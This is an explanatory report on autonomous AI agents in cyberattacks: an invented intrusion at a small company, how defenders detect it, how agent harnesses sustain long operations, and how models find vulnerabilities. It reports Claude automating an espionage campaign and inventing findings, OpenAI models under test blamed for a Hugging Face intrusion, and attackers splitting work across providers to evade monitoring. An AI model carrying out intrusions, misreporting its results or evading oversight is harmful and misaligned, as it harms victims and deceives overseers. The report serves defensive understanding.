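# Autonomous AI in long cybersecurity operations: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and how the activity is detected

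## Vulnerabilities, intrusions and how defenders watch for them

In an autonomous cyber operation, an AI agent does work that a human hacker would otherwise do, breaking into computers or searching for the software flaws that make break-ins possible. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, runs it through software tools and reads the result. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and budget.

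Attackers' use of agents changed quickly during 2026. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded no end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. The report attributed this to the length of the task, during which systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of their progress and could not recover from simple errors. By November Google's threat analysts had found an agent framework that turned newly published software fixes into attacks with no person involved, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The same analysts wrote that the speed and scale of intrusions had changed but the mechanics had not, since attackers still relied on stolen passwords and on systems that nobody had updated. This section therefore begins with an ordinary intrusion.

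### A break-in at a small company

In this invented example, an attacker wants the customer records of a sixty-person company that sells garden furniture online. The company has a web server for the shop, a file server, a customer database and office laptops.

The attacker starts with a program that scans ranges of internet addresses and records which services respond and which software versions they run. The scan finds that the furniture shop uses an outdated version of an order-form component, and that version has a vulnerability. The US standards institute NIST lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*. The most common is a weakness in a system, its security procedures, internal controls or implementation that a threat source could exploit. This definition covers procedures as well as code, so a password that six people share also counts.

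In this case the component's maker published a fix six weeks ago, but the company has not installed it. Such a flaw is called an n-day (NDTV, *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*). A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone finds or uses it, so no fix exists and even a company that installs every update is exposed. Installing updates promptly helps less than it once did. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, estimated that in 2025 exploitation began on average seven days before the patch came out (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

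At 21:40 on Tuesday the attacker sends the order form an exploit, an input that the component mishandles in a way that makes the server run a command the attacker chose. Exploits were the most common means of entry in the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, accounting for 32% of them. Deceptive phone calls were second, at 11%.

A single command achieves little, so the attacker installs a webshell, a malicious script that gives remote control of the web server. Larger operations often use programs that regularly contact the attacker's server for instructions, known as command and control. The web application has few permissions on its machine, so the attacker next looks for a misconfiguration that grants more. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists this as privilege escalation, which means gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network.

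A settings file on the web server contains a password that also opens the file server. There the attacker finds the login details of the bookkeeper, who can read the customer database. This is lateral movement, going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains a standard catalogue of attack techniques, notes that attackers may bring their own remote-access tools for this or use legitimate credentials with the tools already on the network, which may be stealthier. By 03:10 on Thursday, twenty-nine and a half hours after the exploit, the attacker has copied 40,000 customer records to an outside storage account.

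### The same days in the company's records

Computers, networks and online services keep records of what happens on them, and defenders call these records telemetry. Nearly every step above left some.

| What the attacker did | Where a record arose | What the record looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned the shop | Web server and firewall logs | A burst of requests, among many other scans that day |
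| Ran the exploit | Web server log; monitoring program on the server | The shop software starts a command program |
| Controlled the server remotely | Web server and network logs | Repeated requests to a script that the shop never used before |
| Moved to other machines | Login records | The bookkeeper's account logs in from the web server |
| Took the data | Database and network logs | One account reads 40,000 records at night; a large upload follows |

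The monitoring program in the table is an endpoint detection and response (EDR) tool, which records the programs that start on a machine and what they do. Kutscher says that routers and remote-access gateways typically lack EDR and that espionage groups choose them for that reason. Some of those groups stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days, but many organisations delete logs after 90 days, so the evidence of the first entry was gone by the time anyone looked.

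Defenders mainly use rules and anomaly models to turn telemetry into alerts, which are notices that recorded activity may be hostile. A rule raises an alert when a fixed condition is met, such as the shop software starting a command program. Many rules are signatures, which compare activity with traces of earlier attacks, such as file fingerprints, addresses or byte patterns. In a study of agent detection for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) observe that signatures work only if somebody has seen the threat before and it reappears in recognisable form. An anomaly model learns a baseline, for example that the bookkeeper reads about fifty customer records on a working day. It scores each new day's activity by how far it departs from that baseline and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

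The choice of threshold matters because raising it cuts false alerts but also makes the detector miss more real intrusions. Suppose the company's systems produce five million events a day. A detector that misfires on one harmless event in a million produces five false alerts a day, which one person can check. At one in a hundred thousand, it produces fifty.

The furniture company has no security staff and pays an outside firm, where an analyst reviews alerts for several dozen clients. At 21:41 on Tuesday, the rule about the command program fires. It has already fired eleven times that month because of a backup tool, so the analyst closes the alert as another false alarm. At 03:25 on Thursday, the anomaly model flags the bookkeeper's account. An analyst opens that alert at 08:30 and calls the company, and by 10:00 they agree it is an intrusion.

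They now turn to containment, which stops an attacker from going further before anyone has repaired the damage. They cut the web server off from the network, lock the bookkeeper's account, cancel the exposed passwords and block the addresses the attacker used. This takes the shop offline on a working day, which is one reason people hesitate to order it on a weak alert. Containment also doesn't recover records the attacker has already taken.

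Dwell time is the time between the start of an intrusion and its discovery. Here it was a little over thirty-six hours. Tuesday's alert did not end it, even though the software had worked as designed, because nobody yet understood that there was an intrusion. Thirty-six hours is very good by the standards of Mandiant's cases, though the company still lost its data. Kutscher gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11, and a median of 122 days for espionage. These figures cover only intrusions that were discovered and that Mandiant investigated. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the cases, up from 43% in 2024.

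Attackers were getting faster before AI agents contributed much. Often one criminal group breaks in and hands access to another, which extorts the victim. The median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools in advance. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

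### How much of the work the model does

The attacker in this story could have used a language model for a few tasks, many tasks or all of them, and the press often reports all three as "AI attacks" without distinguishing between them.

An attacker helped by a model asks it what a version number implies or how to word a command, and then types the commands. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation to security work, places this at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. In June 2025 the paper still classed level 5, which requires no human intervention under any conditions, as an aspiration.

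In some operations, a model runs most steps under human direction. It scans, writes the exploit and tries the passwords, while a person reads its summaries and approves the important moves. In the September 2025 espionage campaign GTG-1002, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved when to begin exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and which data to take, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025).

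When a model runs the whole operation, a person may supply the goal and the harness, but the agent makes every choice after that. Evidence of this has grown since February 2026, though it is uneven. The framework that Google found, exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after a fix, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. Its server also held data stolen from victims, but NDTV noted that Google did not establish that an exploit from the framework had been used to steal the data. Symantec's researchers captured the instructions of another agent, which was built to take up to 100,000 actions without approval, from scanning to stealing credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* adds that the decoy system that caught the agent never ran its tools, so the capture shows how the agent was designed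 but not that it succeeded. A better example of a real intrusion is the one in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Das and Aryan reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agent signals new phase in cybersecurity risks* that OpenAI attributed it to its own models under test.

Some cases can be classed as human-directed or autonomous, depending on whether one counts campaigns or individual break-ins. HuffPost Greece, relaying a Reuters investigation of October 2026, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who set agents on more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and breached over 100 companies for about $5,000 in computing. The hacker directed the campaign, but the agents found their own way into each site, in one case by spending hours on a connected system instead of the well-defended main application.

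### Expert hours, clock hours and tokens

Claims that an agent can carry out "long" operations use the word in three senses.

Researchers who test models usually measure a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses this measure. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then used each model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds with a given probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model worked. It is only a rough guide, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and find some lengthy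 ones easy.

According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions without its source code) that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a real case in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource and then to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

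The third measure is the token budget, which caps how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI's 16-minute figure holds for a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI chose that low cap to keep results comparable over time. Without it, recent models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. On its simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and judged that performance would probably still improve beyond that. A claim that a model "cannot" do a task of a certain length is therefore incomplete unless it includes the budget.

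The furniture company shows why elapsed time, token use and expert labour don't always rise together. Suppose an agent had run the intrusion and had to wait overnight for the bookkeeper to log in. The wait would add ten hours of elapsed time, hardly any tokens and no expert labour. When searching the file server for passwords, an experienced person opens the likely folders and finishes in twenty minutes, while an agent might read everything, using millions of tokens in less time. Running five copies of the agent on five machines multiplies token use and shortens the elapsed time, while pausing for human approval lengthens it.

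Clock time matters most for detection because defenders need time to receive telemetry, analyze it and contain the intrusion. The six-hour credential theft would have ended long before the median victim in Mandiant's figures noticed anything. Expert hours are more useful for judging which attackers can now attempt an operation, and token counts for estimating what it costs them.

### Two places to watch from

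An intrusion by a human hacker leaves traces mainly in the victim's network. An AI-run operation usually also leaves a record with the model provider, the company that runs the model and can see its users' requests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues similarly distinguish between model and cloud providers, who can see activity when someone calls the model, and network operators, who see it when it reaches their machines.

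The provider's record and the company's record contain different information. An agent must read the result of each action before it chooses the next, so the scan of the furniture shop, the error messages and the password in the settings file would all pass through the provider's systems as text. The provider could follow the reasoning of the attack almost line by line. It could not easily tell whether the company had agreed to the attack, because firms also hire testers to attack their systems, and those testers make the same requests. The company knows it agreed to nothing, but its record of the login from the bookkeeper's account doesn't show that a model was behind it.

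Attackers can also limit what an AI provider records, or avoid outside providers altogether. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign against the Mexican government that used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so each company had a record of only part of the activity. When attackers run an openly published model on their own hardware, no outside provider can monitor it. The agent that Symantec captured was built to run on other people's models, through unprotected servers or stolen access keys. This hides the operator and makes banning an account ineffective.

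Two of the cases above came to light through the attackers' own mistakes rather than in either of these places. Google's analysts found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server open to the internet. Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge could watch the attacks on the online shops live because the hacker's control platform was also exposed. Defenders cannot rely on attackers to keep making this mistake.

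## How an AI agent keeps an operation going for hours or days

The cases so far involved different models and very different attackers, but every agent ran on the same short cycle. A language model on its own answers one request and stops. The harness keeps it working by feeding each result back to it as part of a new request. In an operation that lasts for days, the agent also has to keep track of its earlier work and notice when a step has failed.

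### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's goal. If the model replies with a request to run a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final message instead. One of the Codex tools only stores a plan, which the model can rewrite when a result changes what it should do next.

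Suppose an agent had carried out the intrusion at the furniture company to copy the customer records. It first plans to find the exposed services, get into one of them and look for the database. It requests a scan, which finds an outdated order-form component, so it revises the plan to start there. The exploit works, but the next result shows that the web application has few permissions on its machine. The agent changes the plan again and reads settings files, where it finds the password to the file server. It would repeat the same loop of acting, reading the result and revising the plan whether the operation took ten tool calls or ten thousand.

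The prompt grows with every pass. If each tool call and its result add 2,000 tokens, the hundredth prompt is 200,000 tokens long, and the hundred prompts total about 10 million tokens. Most of that is text the model has already read. Bolin explains that providers can reuse the computation for the repeated text, which lowers the cost. If a token budget counts everything the model reads, repeated text still uses up most of it, so a run can use tens of millions of tokens while the model writes only a small fraction of them.

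### Notes, summaries and subagents

A model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one call, called its context window. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models for AISI, the smallest of which had a window of 200,000 tokens. The agent above fills that window in a hundred calls. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarizes the earlier work and the harness replaces the original text with the summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction once the prompt passed 130,000 tokens.

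A summary can leave out something the agent needs later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted service for long-running agents, notes that it is difficult to know which tokens the agent will need in future turns. At the furniture company, a summary reading "searched the file server, found no customer records" would be accurate but would omit the bookkeeper's login details.

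For this reason, harnesses also keep notes outside the context window. Anthropic's service records every event in a permanent log, and the agent can go back and read any stretch of it. If the harness crashes, a new copy can read the log and resume from the last event. AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, described a harness in which a first agent turns a vague request into lasting files, such as a list of features to build, so that progress can be recovered. An attacking agent would instead need to list the machines it has reached, the passwords that work and the routes it has already tried. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) studied an experimental attacker of this kind at Canada's National Research Council. After each task, its model adds what it has learned to a knowledge base.

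Subagents are another way to save space. A main agent gives a subagent one narrow task, such as searching a single file server, and the subagent works in its own context window and returns a short answer. The main agent never has to read the thousands of file names the subagent searched through. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that the attackers' software in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign divided the work into thousands of small jobs, such as scanning a range of addresses or testing a password. Irregular adds that this also made each job look like ordinary security work.

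Several agents can also attempt the whole task in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, using five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Splitting the budget raised success by 19 and 28 percentage points on two sets of questions that models answer without tools. On the three benchmarks where a model works in a persistent environment, the gain was only 3 to 6 points, and some of the newest models did worse with ten short runs on the mathematics benchmark. An intrusion is more like the tasks in a persistent environment. Ten short runs would each have to repeat the scan and the break-in, and all ten might run out of tokens before reaching the database.

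Many harnesses also separate doing the work from checking it. InfoQ (2026) reported on a three-agent harness from Anthropic that separates evaluation from generation and refines its output over five to fifteen rounds, in runs of up to four hours. The Canadian attacker has a planner, an executor that runs the commands, and a validator that compares the output with a success criterion and decides whether to continue, retry or stop. The planner and the validator use the same model, so the validator may miss a mistaken assumption in the plan.

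### Why long chains fail

If an operation needs *n* steps in a row and an agent completes each one independently with probability *p*, the whole operation succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from the first scan to full takeover, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. An agent with a 96% chance of completing each step would finish about 27% of its attempts (0.96³²).

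If the agent retries each failed step once, the probability that a step fails both times is 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016. The chain of 32 steps then succeeds with probability 0.9984³², about 95%.

| Success per step | 32 steps without retries | 32 steps with one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 96% | 27% | 95% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

If an agent succeeds on 90% of steps, and retries succeed at the same rate, retrying each failed step once raises the success rate per step to 99%. A harness that detects and repeats failed steps can therefore help as much as a better model.

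The example assumes that all steps are equally hard, that their results are independent, and that the agent notices every failure and can repeat the step. In real operations, the difficulty tends to be concentrated in a few steps. Lohrasbi and colleagues found it mostly in obtaining login details and moving between machines. In one of their two scenarios, no agent got past the seventh of ten stages that an expert had laid out in advance. If 31 steps were certain to succeed and one had a 27% chance, the chain would still succeed 27% of the time, but retrying that step once would raise the figure only to 47%.

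Retrying also helps less when the agent repeats the mistake that made the first attempt fail. Agents in the Canadian study assumed that login details for one account would work for another, then switched from tool to tool without questioning the assumption. Five language models reviewed the logs of eight runs from the scenario where no agent passed the seventh stage. In these runs, an expert or the agent itself had set the stages beforehand. All five models judged that the agent made no meaningful change of strategy after failure in any of the eight runs.

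An agent can retry only the failures it notices. If the agent with the 96% rate noticed only half of its failures, its chance of finishing with retries would drop from 95% to 51%. Some steps also allow only one try. Repeated wrong passwords can lock an account, and a failed exploit can crash the service it targets. A defender who sees the first attempt may disconnect the machine before the second.

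The formula can also underestimate the chance of success, because real networks often have more than one route to the goal. In one run in the Canadian study, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to extract stored login details, so it tried common passwords on many accounts and reached its goal.

### Typical failures, and which have become rarer

Agents used to lose track of their work much more often. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's March 2026 study with Irregular, reports that many earlier models soon stopped improving because they struggled to track the state of a task, recover from failures and plan far ahead. Models released since November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. Anthropic saw a narrower improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window,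 so Anthropic added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer stopped early, and the resets served no purpose.

There is less evidence that agents have stopped inventing findings. In GTG-1002, Claude regularly claimed access it did not have or presented public information as a discovery. Irregular writes that people had to check the results, which slowed the campaign. Automatic checks cannot yet fully replace human ones. In the Canadian study, some validators accepted the creation of a file or the start of a program as proof that an attack had worked. A separate model rated how cautious the validators' explanations were on a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.92 when they reported failure but 0.70 when they reported success. No human labels confirmed these ratings. The attacking models in both the campaign and the study dated from 2025 or earlier, so neither shows whether newer agents invent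 fewer findings.

Dead ends remained common in tests published in mid-2026. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran six agents through eight simulated company networks, with up to 500 steps and two hours per attempt. Of the 156 machines, 113 were decoys that led nowhere, and agents wasted many steps on machines with no usable weakness. Experienced testers would first rank the machines by what each one exposes and what it might lead to. Agents also overlooked clues in places they had already reached. In one network, they broke into an internal wiki but did not search it systematically for the login details that opened the company's code repository, so they missed the rest of the attack path.

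Results also varied widely between runs. On a separate set of web applications, GPT-5.5 found 31 known vulnerabilities across three attempts, but found only 17 of them more than once. On one of the simulated networks, it used a ready-made attack toolkit against a vulnerable messaging service and failed, but in another run it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. Newer models are more consistent. McFadyen and colleagues found that they solved the tasks within their reach in a larger share of attempts, and among AISI's cyber tasks, the improvement was greatest on the hardest. However, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

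### What a larger token budget buys

A larger token budget lets an agent make more of the retries, checks and changes of plan described above. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates the possible effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is a little over five points per doubling. At that rate, another 50 million tokens would add only about five more points.

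In AISI's study, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when their budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, runs cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so even attackers with little money could afford them.

Longer tasks need more tokens even when the agent works efficiently. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software-engineering tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person a minute took thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task took millions. Work that would take a person a week takes billions. On the fitted curve, doubling the human time multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2. AISI expects The Last Ones to take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

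A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one recent model's time horizon at 80% reliability rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million.

The gain from larger budgets has limits. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It falls at first as larger budgets allow more runs to finish, then rises as further tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or reached a dead end. The turning point depends on the model. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving on AISI's shorter cyber tasks at a cap of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it could not complete the remaining steps, while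 Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the range.

Extra tokens seem to help most when the agent can check its own work. An exploit gives quick feedback because the agent can see whether the command ran on the target. But those cyber tests gave more help than a real attacker would get, since the harness showed the model whether it had completed the task. Feedback is harder to get in defensive investigations. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attack exercises with BOTS v1, a benchmark in which agents investigate security logs. More spending raised success on the attack exercises. On BOTS v1, it often went to further log searches after the agent had missed the crucial field or skipped a necessary check. These results come from only two benchmarks, but they suggest that defenders may not be able to match an attacker's agent simply by buying as many tokens.

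### Compared with a human team

An agent does not tire, and its operator can start many copies at any hour. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports the most direct comparison with people so far, in which professional testers and several agents worked on a university's live network. One agent, ARTEMIS, compared favourably with the professionals at a fraction of the cost. The professionals worked for up to ten hours, whereas most such tests last one to two weeks, so the trial provides little evidence about endurance. The sample was also too small for firm statistical conclusions. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that its defences would otherwise have blocked, so being noticed was much less of a setback than it would normally be.

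This matters because an agent gains much of its advantage by trying more things. Five independent attempts at the 32-step chain, each with a 27% chance of success, give a 79% chance that at least one succeeds, but they can also leave up to five times as many records in the target's telemetry as a single attempt. A human intruder who wants to stay hidden might try two promising machines and leave the others alone. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested repeatedly set off honeypots, which are decoy services meant to reveal intruders, and left warnings in the logs. AISI's simulated networks did not penalize actions that would trigger an alert, so an agent could score well by trying everything.

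## How agents find vulnerabilities

The intruder at the furniture company used a flaw that the component's maker had already published. When software has no published flaw, attackers have to find a new one, and so do defenders who want to repair it before an attacker exploits it. Agents search for new flaws in four main ways, each suited to different kinds.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Flaws it suits |
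|---|---|---|---|
| Reading source code | The program's code, often with its documentation | A place in the code and a reason why it could fail | Logic errors, missing permission checks, misused cryptography |
| Fuzzing | A program that runs, and some sample inputs | An input that makes the program crash | Memory errors in code that reads files or network messages |
| Comparing versions | The program before and after a fix | The flaw that the fix removed, or a similar one that it missed | N-days and repeated mistakes |
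| Probing a running service | A network address | A request, with a response that reveals the flaw | Missing access checks, injected commands, bad settings |

### From source code to a live website

An agent reading source code looks for cases where a programmer's assumption fails, such as the assumption that a list will never hold more than a certain number of items. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running record of the flaws its Claude models find, including a simple one in the cryptography library NSS. The code had room for 22 optional parts of a connection message, but a message could contain 23, and the extra one overwrote neighbouring memory.

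Code analysers that predate language models mostly search for patterns that someone defined in advance. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program built into phones, cars and servers. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he explains that an AI analyser can also detect code that doesn't do what the comment beside it says, breaks the rules of a network protocol or misuses another project's library. He adds that AI tools find more vulnerabilities of familiar kinds, but none has yet reported a new kind to curl.

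His post includes the report from a search of curl that someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview ran for him. Anthropic had at first given that model only to selected organisations. Subagents read 178,000 lines of code in parallel, and the main session reread the relevant code before recording each suspected flaw. Even with that check, this method produces an argument that something could go wrong, and the argument may be mistaken.

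A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones crash it. Suppose an image viewer sets aside memory based on the width stated at the start of a picture file. If a row of pixels in the file is longer than that width, the viewer may write past the end of that memory. In the worst cases, an attacker can use a memory error like this to run commands. Fuzzing is decades older than language models, but an agent can do the preparation, which includes writing the small program that passes inputs to one part of the code and reading that code to choose inputs that random changes would rarely produce.

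Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a public service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. It grades the worst crash on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that the test covers roughly 7,000 entry points. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top level once, while Mythos Preview reached it on ten fully patched targets. A fuzzer usually misses flaws that cause no crash, such as one that would let the furniture shop's software show one customer's order to another.

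Comparing a program's versions before and after a fix reveals where the flaw was. The exploit_agent framework used this method to attack websites that nobody had updated. The same comparison can lead to unknown flaws, since programmers repeat mistakes and some fixes are incomplete. In the curl search, Mythos Preview went through the project's list of past vulnerabilities and looked for variants elsewhere in the code.

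An agent that probes a running service usually has no source code, so it first has to discover which pages and input fields exist, then send requests and interpret the replies. At the furniture shop, it might change the order number in a web address and receive a stranger's order. Liu and colleagues tested agents on 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities of 17 types. Given only each application's address, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 16.1% of the vulnerabilities. The rate rose to 33.0% with more concrete hints, which named the vulnerable pages and, at the most detailed level, the type of flaw. Overlooked pages therefore explain only part of the failure. The agents also found some vulnerabilities that the researchers had not included, among them a zero-day in ComfyUI, an image-generation program.

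### Why confirmation is the bottleneck

Suppose an agent reports 1,000 suspected vulnerabilities and 50 of them (5%) are real. A check that keeps 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones would leave 45 real ones and about 10 false ones, raising the share that are real from 5% to about 83%.

The result depends mostly on how well the check rejects false suspicions, because there are so many of them. If it let through 10% of them instead of 1%, 95 false reports would remain alongside the same 45 real ones, and only about a third of the reports would be real. If it still let through 1% but kept 80% of the real flaws instead of 90%, it would lose five more of them, but 81% of the remaining reports would be real.

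People have to spend time reviewing each false report. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that a single report occupied three or four members of curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each. Even at the low end, 1,000 unchecked reports would take 1,500 hours of work, compared with about 80 for the 55 that passed the check.

An agent can do some of the checking of its own findings. If it claims a memory error, it can build an input to trigger the error and see whether the program crashes. If it claims that a fix removed a flaw, it can run the same input on the versions before and after the fix. For a flaw in a permission rule, it can try to read data that should be off limits. A second model can also review the agent's argument.

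These checks can show that a bug exists, but not always that it is a vulnerability. A bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker could reach the faulty code and gain something by it, and judging that requires knowing how people use the software. For example, a crash that happens only when users type an unusual combination of settings on their own computers may harm nobody.

### Tests in which the answers are known

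Discovery is easier to measure when researchers already know where the flaws are. For its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA, the US military's research agency, planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. In the final in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair the flaws without human help. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. The systems combined language models with fuzzers and conventional analysers, so the results do not show how much the models contributed. The models available then were also much weaker than those of 2026.

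*CyberGym* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the usual test of individual models. It uses 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. For each one, the agent receives the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The benchmark runs that input on the unpatched and patched versions and counts the flaw as reproduced if only the unpatched version crashes, so no person needs to judge the answer.

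With one attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51% of the tasks, Opus 4.6 solved 67% and Mythos Preview solved 83%. By June 2026, the results site LLM Stats listed GPT-5.5 at 82%, just behind Mythos Preview. The best openly published model, GLM-5.1, scored 69%.

The developers reported all seven results on that list, and nobody had verified them. The tests also differed in design. Tech Jacks Solutions, a site for security teams, notes that the original CyberGym paper used 300 of the tasks, whereas Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on all 1,507. High scores also make it hard to tell the best models apart. The research organisation Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, and that this hid a real difference in skill at developing exploits.

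CyberGym also makes the search easier than it is in practice, because the agent starts with a description of the flaw. A high score shows that a model can confirm a suspected memory error, the step at which most worthless reports fail. It is weaker evidence that the model would have known where to look without the description. A separate benchmark, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a flaw into a working exploit.

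### What developers have counted in real software

AI developers usually announce how many flaws a model reported, which can be far more than the software's maintainers accept. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries (Underhill, *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, 2026). It described three of them. In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, Malcolm (2026) found that none of the three seemed to have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. He did not know whether the maintainers thought the flaws unimportant, and he wondered whether the rest lacked entries too.

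Anthropic has since published much more detail in its dashboard for 2 November 2026, which covers flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found in open-source software.

| Stage | Findings | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by a model | 37,966 | Claude |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Judged real | 6,009 | Outside security firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic and the firms |
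| Answered | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. That rate may not hold for the rest, because they had reviewed only about 17% of the total and Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

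Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the 94.2% rate counts duplicates as real, along with bugs that maintainers will not fix, for instance because no attacker could normally reach them. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings. It calls the rate only a proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

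A patch is the clearest sign in these figures that a maintainer took a finding seriously, since a reply may be a rejection. By November maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, up from about 6% on 22 May (97 patches for 1,596 reports), according to the dashboard quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). A flaw may remain unpatched even if the report was correct. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

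The same update shows that the model overrated the severity of many real bugs. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 valid but confirmed that rating for only 1,094.

Some of the strongest evidence comes from companies that searched their own software. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla maintains Firefox, so both counts reflect the judgement of the people responsible for the code. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities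 in total. Outsiders could not check that figure because Anthropic withheld most of the details to keep attackers from using them before users had updated.

### What the reports looked like to curl's maintainers

curl received AI-written reports long before the models were good at the work. By July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions were what Stenberg calls AI slop, and only about 5% of all submissions had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. The team therefore had to read about twenty reports for each real flaw. In February 2026 it ended its programme of cash rewards, which had encouraged people to submit whatever a model produced.

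Two months later, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 to 16% of submissions were confirmed vulnerabilities, back to the 2024 level or slightly above. More of the remaining submissions than before identified ordinary bugs. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In a poll he described as unscientific, more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Firefox, reported the same trend.

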